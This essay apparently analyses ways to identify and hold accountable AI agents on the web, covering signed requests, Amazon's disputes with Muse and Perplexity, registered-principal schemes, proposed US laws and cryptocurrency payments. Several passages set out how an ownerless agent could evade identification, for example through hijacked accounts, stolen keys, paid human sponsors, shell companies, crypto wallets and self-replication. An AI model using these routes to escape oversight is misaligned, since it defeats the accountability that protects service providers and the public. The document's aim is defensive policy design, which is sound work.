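Measurements of agent traffic depend on the method used to identify agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that visits to US shops through links from generative AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025. Because this figure is based on the link each visitor followed, it mostly counts people who asked a chatbot for shopping advice and then clicked, and it leaves out agents that go straight to a shop's website. The growth also started from a tiny base, and these visitors were less likely than others to buy anything.

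Other ways of counting have different gaps:

| How the counter recognises AI | What it counts | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| A link from a chatbot | People sent to a site by AI | Agents that go there directly |
| A cryptographic signature | Agents whose operators declare them | Every undeclared agent |
| Browser and behaviour signals | Visitors that look automated | Agents in ordinary browsers, and people who look like bots |
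| More forms or complaints arriving | Demand that AI may have caused | Whether a person or an agent sent them |

Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Loosemore found that in cases like this one, people were using AI to help with their own submissions, and he did not find large numbers of agents acting by themselves.

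Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites, can count signed requests accurately because they verify the signatures. But Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* described signing as still niche on the open web in August 2026, so a count of signed requests gives only a minimum figure for agent traffic. Both companies also sell protection against bots and gain customers when website owners worry about agents.

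Security vendors have the same interest. In ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, an executive of Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, writes that legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics and that neither identifies itself. The article gives no sample size or error rates. The claim is also too broad, because some legitimate agents identify themselves.

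### Declared and undeclared agents

An agent that runs in a browser on its operator's servers can declare itself by signing its requests. Other agents work inside the customer's own browser or phone, so the website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as from the customer. Loosemore, whose consultancy Public Digital advises organisations on online services, tells them to treat a logged-in session as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a human is clicking.

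The older way to identify a program is the user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or bot. Anyone can change this text. A sample request that Cloudflare published for its own web scanner has the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on Windows, and only the signature identifies the request as Cloudflare's.

An ownerless agent on a rented server would have no known operator to declare and no customer's browser to work in. So it might stand out more than a legitimate shopping assistant, unless it had stolen a session or borrowed a willing person's computer.

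### How a signed request works

The main system for declaring agents is called Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a public and a private key, like those behind a passkey, and keeps the private one for signing requests.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website. It also signs the directory to prove that it holds the matching private key.
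3. When an agent asks a website for a page, the operator's software signs parts of the request. It adds the signature, an identifier for the key and the address of the directory.
4. The website looks up the public key, fetching the directory if it has not seen the key before, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts, the check fails.
5. The website then applies its own rules. It can admit the agent, limit how many pages it requests, ask for payment or refuse it.

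Requests also carry an expiry time and a random number. In an example from Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, an OpenAI agent's signature points to chatgpt.com and expires after an hour. A copied signature could not be used after that, and a website that stores the random number can refuse a second use within the hour.

The standard is still a draft, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes internet standards, adopted on 1 September 2026, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Lumar reports that OpenAI already signs its agents' requests and that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, does so by default.

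### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the request came from the holder of a particular private key. If the directory is on chatgpt.com, the website can reasonably conclude that the agent runs on OpenAI's system. It can then complain to OpenAI about bad behaviour or block all of OpenAI's agents.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a bot that works for the company running it from an agent that works for end users. An agent's operator may therefore use one key to sign requests from a great many people. The website can't tell from the signature which of them sent the agent, whether that person authorised a given purchase, or whether they are still supervising the agent. To identify a user who is running a fraud, the website needs either the operator's help or a login of its own.

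A signature does not prove that the operator is a company either. Anybody who controls a website can create a key and publish a directory, so an ownerless agent with a domain name could produce valid signatures. Its key would work as a pseudonym that a website could recognise and ban, but the agent could then create another key for almost nothing. Douceur identified this weakness in systems with no trusted issuer.

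The protection therefore comes from the list of operators that a website trusts. An operator can register its directory with Cloudflare through a form, and Cloudflare has proposed a wider system of registries. Each agent would have a kind of contact card naming its operator, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. The name is useful only if somebody has checked it. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's version makes Cloudflare the gatekeeper, which helps its business and could disadvantage small operators.

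A rogue agent might also get a trusted signature without making a key. If it ran through a hijacked account on a platform that signs requests by default, its requests would presumably carry the platform's signature until someone noticed. Stealing an operator's private key would be more serious, because the thief could sign requests from any machine until the operator replaced the key.

### How services have responded

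Some services block agents. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had just launched. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's shop saw a message that the agent was unauthorised and that its access broke the conditions of use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

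Amazon recognised Muse without a declaration, which suggests that undeclared agents can sometimes be told apart from people. But TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) notes that Muse runs on Meta's cloud machines, which may have made it easier to recognise than software on a customer's laptop. Amazon also had reasons beyond security for the block. It earned $68 billion from advertising the previous year, and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the adverts. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

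Other services could offer agents a separate way in. Loosemore recommends that a service check who runs the agent, what the customer allowed it to do and whether the request is within the service's own limits. A purchase above a certain amount might require fresh confirmation from the customer, who would get a receipt and a way to undo the purchase. Such limits also apply to agents that don't identify themselves as agents. They would do more to protect a customer whose agent makes a mistake than to stop an agent with no owner, which could give itself permission and confirm its own purchases.

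A website can also give agents tools to use inside an ordinary browser. WebMCP, for example, lets a site offer functions such as searching or submitting a form, so the agent does not have to work out where to click. The Arkose executive warns that fraudsters could use the same functions to buy things or log in as the customer.

Sites could also use pay-per-crawl, which bills automated visitors for the pages they fetch. sysdesign-wiki's *Signed Bot Request* notes that such a system requires a cryptographic identity first, because it must identify which bot to bill. An anonymous agent with money therefore could not get in just by offering to pay. Paying for a page is also different from opening an account, and an operator that pays may still run agents that do harm.

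### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's best-known dispute over shopping agents is with the AI company Perplexity. It began in November 2024, when Amazon found that a Perplexity feature was buying goods through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, according to Amazon's complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon could not tell from Comet's user-agent string whether the assistant was active.

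In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity, which makes an AI shopping assistant, of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, but the appeals court put that order on hold the same month (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

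On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Comet runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

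Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. It cited an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case without examining the question. The hacking law is also mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might also have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

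Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. He wrote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The reasoning may protect an agent like Muse less, because Muse runs on Meta's machines instead of the customer's.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

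When an agent shops for a user of Perplexity's Comet browser, that user is a customer who agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon can close the customer's account, and it can sue Perplexity. With an ownerless agent there may be nobody to sue, so Amazon would have to detect and block it. According to the court record, Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above $5,000. Amazon initially succeeded in blocking it, but the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately changed the assistant's user-agent string.

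### Accounts meant for agents

Some services expect an agent to hold or use the account, and they ask for different kinds of identity:

| Service | What the agent gets | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | A key for posting on a social network | The user who started the registration |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A place to run, with signed requests | An AWS customer with a phone number and a payment method |
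| World's AgentKit | Proof that a human backs it | A person whose irises World has scanned |
| AgentLair | A public key and an agent identifier | An operator whose name is not in the sample public record |

The sample public identity record for an agent in AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* contains only a key, an account number, the agent's name and a status. AgentLair describes this record as identity. It offers a separate credential, which it describes as accountability, to show whether the agent's operator has something to lose. A website that accepts only the identity record could recognize an agent it had dealt with before, but would not know whom to contact if the agent did harm.

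An email or hosting company that let agents sign up with only a key and a cryptocurrency payment would remove several obstacles for an ownerless agent, but the agent might still not get into other services. Many platforms already block virtual phone numbers, and they could also refuse email addresses from a provider known to serve unidentified agents. Such a provider would have a reason to monitor its customers, since too much abuse could make its addresses useless to honest agents as well.

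### Whether declared agents make rogue ones easier to find

Admitting legitimate agents could make rogue ones harder to find. Website operators had good reason to block automated visitors when nearly all of them were abusive, but if most are customers' assistants, automation is much weaker evidence of abuse. Customers may also dislike extra checks that stop their assistants from finishing a task, so operators will be tempted to remove those checks.

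But declarations could restore some of the signal. If honest agents sign their requests, a website can admit them and treat the remaining automation with more suspicion. How well this works depends on how many honest agents sign. Suppose that R rogue agents and L legitimate agents visit a website, and that a share d of the legitimate ones declare themselves. If no rogue agents do, then

rogue share of undeclared agents = R / (R + (1 − d)L)

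The table uses invented numbers, with 1,000 rogue agents in every row:

| Situation | Legitimate agents | Undeclared legitimate agents | Rogue share of undeclared agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers use agents | 100 | 100 | 91% |
| Many do, and none declare | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Half declare | 10,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| 90% declare | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 99% declare | 10,000 | 100 | 91% |

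In this example, declarations fully restore the old signal only when 99% of legitimate agents sign. If 90% sign, blocking every undeclared agent would turn away one customer's agent for each rogue one. A website might instead ask undeclared agents for a phone code or other proof, which would annoy honest users less than a block.

The calculation assumes that the website can detect undeclared automation. In Ousat and colleagues' experiment, agents in browsers with an established history scored as well as a site could expect from a person. Such agents are also less likely to sign, because they use the customer's browser rather than the operator's servers. If they become the most popular kind, even a successful signing system may leave most agents undeclared.

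The effect will probably differ between opening an account and using one. Comet's users already had Amazon accounts. A website could let agents shop in established accounts but still require a person to be present at sign-up, so the check would still help detect a rogue agent that has no account. That rule would be harder to justify if customers started asking their assistants to sign them up for new services.

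Traffic totals cannot settle the question, because a count of signed requests includes only the agents that declare themselves. Companies that make browser agents could report how often their agents visit particular websites, and the websites could compare those numbers with the automation they detected. Websites would also need to publish how many declared and undeclared agents they later banned for abuse, and how many of the agents they blocked were working for real customers.

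A trial would give better evidence. A large website could offer the signed route to a random half of its visitors and keep its existing checks for the rest, then follow the new accounts in both groups for several months. If the signed route led to fewer abusive accounts without turning away more customers, that would support the case for declarations. Researchers would also have to send some undeclared agents through both routes, because the website's own counts would miss any agents it failed to detect.

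## Requirements that every agent have a registered principal

A signed web request can show which operator's system an agent runs on, but not who is responsible for it. A registered-principal requirement would make services refuse any agent without a verified person or company on record. Most honest agents could comply by naming their users. An ownerless agent would have to lie, find somebody to pose as its principal, or use services that the rule does not cover.

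### How closely each design ties an agent to a person

The least strict design gives each agent an ID that doesn't have to name its user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for every instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID can also carry information such as the company running the system and its past incidents. Chan and colleagues thought a user's identity might belong in the ID only in high-stakes settings.

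The ID mainly helps people trace harm. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents that make phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to the agent that created it, so police can work back from one call to the original agent and its user. A scammer could avoid this by using a company that issues no IDs, unless the phone service refused agents without one. But Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, and said that agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps with stricter limits on use.

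Authenticated delegation links an agent's identifier to a user and a permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) designed it to let a service confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

"Know your agent" checks would apply the idea behind "know your customer" (KYC) checks to software. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) lists the information a financial market would need about an agent's payment, including who authorised it, what limits applied and how to reconstruct it afterwards. Gong assumes that the legal principal is a person or an institution.

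Payment-network schemes can rely on a check that a bank has already done on its cardholder. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the purchase, so the agent cannot use approval for one purchase to make another. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for agent checkout, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). But AP2 can also run over cryptocurrency, in which case a bank may not have checked the user who signed the mandate. Mao, Wang and colleagues found no widely adopted version of AP2 in early 2026, in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*.

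*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest design. The design ties each agent to a liable human, limits how long the agent's authority lasts, and requires collateral in advance. It also compares the agent's behaviour with its declared model, to catch anyone who swaps in a different one. However, the human logs in through existing systems, so the service can identify the liable person only as reliably as those systems do.

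### One purchase, from permission to revocation

Suppose that Alice wants an agent to buy her a plane ticket for up to $400. Under South and colleagues' design, the purchase would go like this:

1. Alice logs in to an identity provider such as Google, which issues a token describing her. Many websites already let people log in this way.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
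3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline. The airline verifies them, confirms that the permission belongs to this user and this agent, and checks that the order is within the limits.
5. The airline sells the ticket and can keep a record of whose authority the agent used.
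6. Alice withdraws her permission. The next service that checks will refuse the agent.

Withdrawing permission doesn't cancel the ticket, and it has no effect on services that check only at sign-up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which an agent that works for several people keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation is still valid. This makes sense for an office assistant, but an ownerless agent with three sponsors could lose two of them and still have access.

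South and colleagues would also accept something as simple as an email account as the user's identity. An agent could open an email account, name that account as its user and sign its own permission. Delegation therefore amounts to a registered-principal requirement only when the service requires a verified identity.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no US federal law requiring AI agents to have a registered principal. The nearest measures are:

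| Measure | Status | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and payment KYC | Binding | Banks and payment firms identify their customers |
| Cloud customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024 | US cloud companies verify foreign customers |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Each agent has a link to its human operator's identity |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Bill, July 2026 | AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose |
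| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill, September 2026 | National standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents |

Bank know-your-customer (KYC) checks already keep an agent from opening an account in its own right because, as Gong points out, the agent would first have to pass onboarding and identity screening.

The cloud rule has been in preparation for almost six years. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write it in January 2021, and President Biden extended the order in October 2023 to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). The proposal would make cloud companies verify both a foreign customer and the people who ultimately own it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department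 of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a company blog post from 2026, still treats the final version as unpublished and says that companies would have a year to comply. Even if the rule takes effect, an agent with an American sponsor might avoid the check, because the rule applies to foreign customers.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to a registered-principal requirement. The Federal Trade Commission would set identity and security standards and certify independent bodies to vet companies that supply agents. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved supplier, according to 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026). Users could also grant and withdraw an agent's permissions. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI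 agents, lawmaker says* describes the result as a federal registry of trusted agents. As described, the draft would open large platforms to approved agents but would not require every service to block unapproved ones.

The two bills are further from requiring every agent to have a registered principal. The crawler bill is about programs that read websites, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, covers agents inside government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). An agent with no owner, running on a rented server, might never enter such a network.

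### Willing sponsors and shell companies

A willing sponsor could register as the principal of an agent that they do not direct. Chan and colleagues compare lending one's identity in this way to buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to track or prevent. They hoped that people would hesitate because the borrower could damage the lender's reputation. But the North Korean workers found Americans who would lend their names, some for less than 1% of the earnings. An agent might also be able to advertise for a sponsor, since Qu and colleagues report that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through online platforms.

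A sponsor at least gives victims someone to pursue, though this helps them only if the sponsor has money.

Liability gives potential sponsors a reason to refuse an agent. Under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed were authorised, though South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this applies to autonomous software. They cite a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave customers, despite arguing that it was not liable. Qu and colleagues would keep liability on anyone who materially enables or benefits from an agent, especially anyone who left out required safeguards. They also consider giving the agent a limited legal status, so that a court could freeze its funds or make it carry insurance, but they warn that full legal personhood could protect the people behind a harmful agent.

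A deposit does not require a court to find the sponsor later. If the sponsor earns w, and the service has a probability q of discovering the arrangement and keeping the deposit D, then sponsoring loses money on average when

D > w/q

With a fee of $100 and a 20% chance of discovery, the deposit would have to exceed $500. But the agent could put up the money itself, leaving the sponsor with nothing at risk. For an agent that costs $6 a day to run, $500 equals 83 days of operation. Honest developers would have to tie up the same sum for each agent. Letting one deposit cover several agents would help them, but would also give attackers the kind of discount that Maleki and colleagues found with shared SIM cards.

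A shell company can act as the registered principal rather than a person. If the service checks who ultimately owns the company, the agent still needs a false identity or a person to pose as the owner. But the company gives that person some protection, because a victim who sues it may find that it has no money. Services could ask owners for a personal guarantee, as lenders often do with small firms. Limiting the number of agents per company would be harder, since a legitimate business may run thousands.

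### When the principal disappears

A principal can die, go out of business or lose interest while the agent keeps running. The registry would still show a verified name, but nobody would be supervising the agent. Qu and colleagues argue that the threat of liability depends on an owner who remains identifiable and accountable. They add that if an agent rewrites its strategies and copies itself, it may end up so different from the original that a court would struggle to connect its acts to a particular developer.

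It may be easier to trace an agent to a person through its payments than through its code. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share a wallet with their developer, agents that pay the developer part of their surplus, and agents that keep everything. They expect the first two arrangements to appear sooner because developers profit from them. Payments might therefore link many early self-funding agents to a person. A developer who shares the wallet can also cut off the agent's funding by withdrawing the money.

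The people behind an agent can lose control of it in stages. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose identity depends on a cryptographic key on a public blockchain. Once the agent can earn and spend money with that key, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding money. Moving the key into protected hardware, or splitting it among several parties, removes the operator's control too. The paper therefore requires that people be able to vote to pause the agent before it is allowed to earn money and reproduce.

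Periodic renewal deals with an absent principal more directly. If permission expires every T days and services check it, an abandoned agent lasts at most T days, and T/2 on average if the principal can disappear at any time. That average would be about 15 days with monthly renewal and six months with yearly renewal. Renewal has to require something the agent cannot do, because an agent in Alice's logged-in browser could click "renew" for her. A fingerprint on her phone would be better. Willing sponsors could still keep renewing for a fee, as Idena's participants did. Honest agents would also stop in the middle of a task when their owners forgot to renew.

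### Paying with a key instead of an account

A registered-principal rule works only where a service requires an account or an identity. A cryptocurrency wallet that its owner controls needs neither. Any computer can generate the keys, and the network transfers funds when it receives a valid signature, regardless of who or what made it.

Pay-per-request protocols use such wallets to sell services without accounts. In x402, which Coinbase started, a purchase has three steps:

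1. The agent asks a server for something, such as data or computing.
2. The server replies with the web's long-neglected status code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions that software can read.
3. The agent pays from its wallet and repeats the request, and the server provides the service.

The seller doesn't need a billing address, a stored card, or an earlier relationship with the buyer. Mao and colleagues describe x402 as having early users but no formal standard. They consider another protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, more mature. Some sellers of model access and cloud computing already accept cryptocurrency.

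Identity checks have stopped agents in tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues), a survey that the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) released in June 2026, cites 2025 experiments by Black and colleagues. The models could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to outside machines, including renting cloud servers, but they struggled with identity verification. Newer models may do better, and a host that accepts a key in place of an identity would remove that obstacle for any model.

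But Allen and colleagues reject the idea that a wallet makes an agent independent, since whoever runs its model or server can still switch it off. A host that receives complaints can do this without knowing who the customer is. There is also reason to doubt that many agents support themselves this way. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most AI-agent cryptocurrency platforms showed no clear evidence of autonomous trading in separate research covering more than 1,900 projects.

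Governments have mainly regulated the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, exchanges are money transmitters, but people who only hold and spend cryptocurrency are not. An agent paid in dollars would have to use an exchange or find a private buyer, but one that earns and spends cryptocurrency might never need to. Its suppliers may use an exchange to pay their own bills, but the exchange would then learn who the suppliers are, not who their customers are. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if no human directs the agent's transactions.

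Freezing funds could work better. Payments over x402 mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar. The two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze these tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. The authorities would need to know the agent's wallet address, but not its principal. An agent could switch to a token that nobody can freeze, though its value would be less predictable and fewer sellers might accept it.

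A stricter rule would require hosting companies to identify every customer, however the customer pays. It would close the gap only in countries that adopted it.

### Small developers, privacy and powerful registries

A large AI company could register its users' agents automatically, but a student running an open model on a home computer would have to register the agent personally. Chan and colleagues warn that such users could be locked out of services or forced to go through a company. They suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would make identifiers cheaper, but the requirements that most deter sponsors, such as passport checks and deposits, would be the hardest to provide cheaply because an automated service could not easily handle them.

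Registration also threatens anonymity. A person might reasonably want an agent to research an illness or contact a journalist without leaving a record of who sent it. Even a nameless ID can reveal a lot about a person if their agent uses it everywhere, much as cookies can be used to track people across websites. Chan and colleagues add that a hacker or an overreaching government could obtain the database linking IDs to users. Services might also use the records to rank people and unfairly refuse those who resemble past offenders.

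South and colleagues' design has the same privacy problem as online Aadhaar checks, because the identity provider can see which services each agent visits. Credentials that services can verify by themselves, like those in EU wallets, would reduce this tracking, but South and colleagues say such credentials need extra work to support revocation and renewal.

If most services relied on the same few registries, those registries would have great power over who could use an agent. A mistaken ban could stop a small company's agents on all of those services at once, and a registry that also sold agents would have a reason to hinder its competitors. Many registries would spread that power, but an ownerless agent could then choose the one with the weakest checks.
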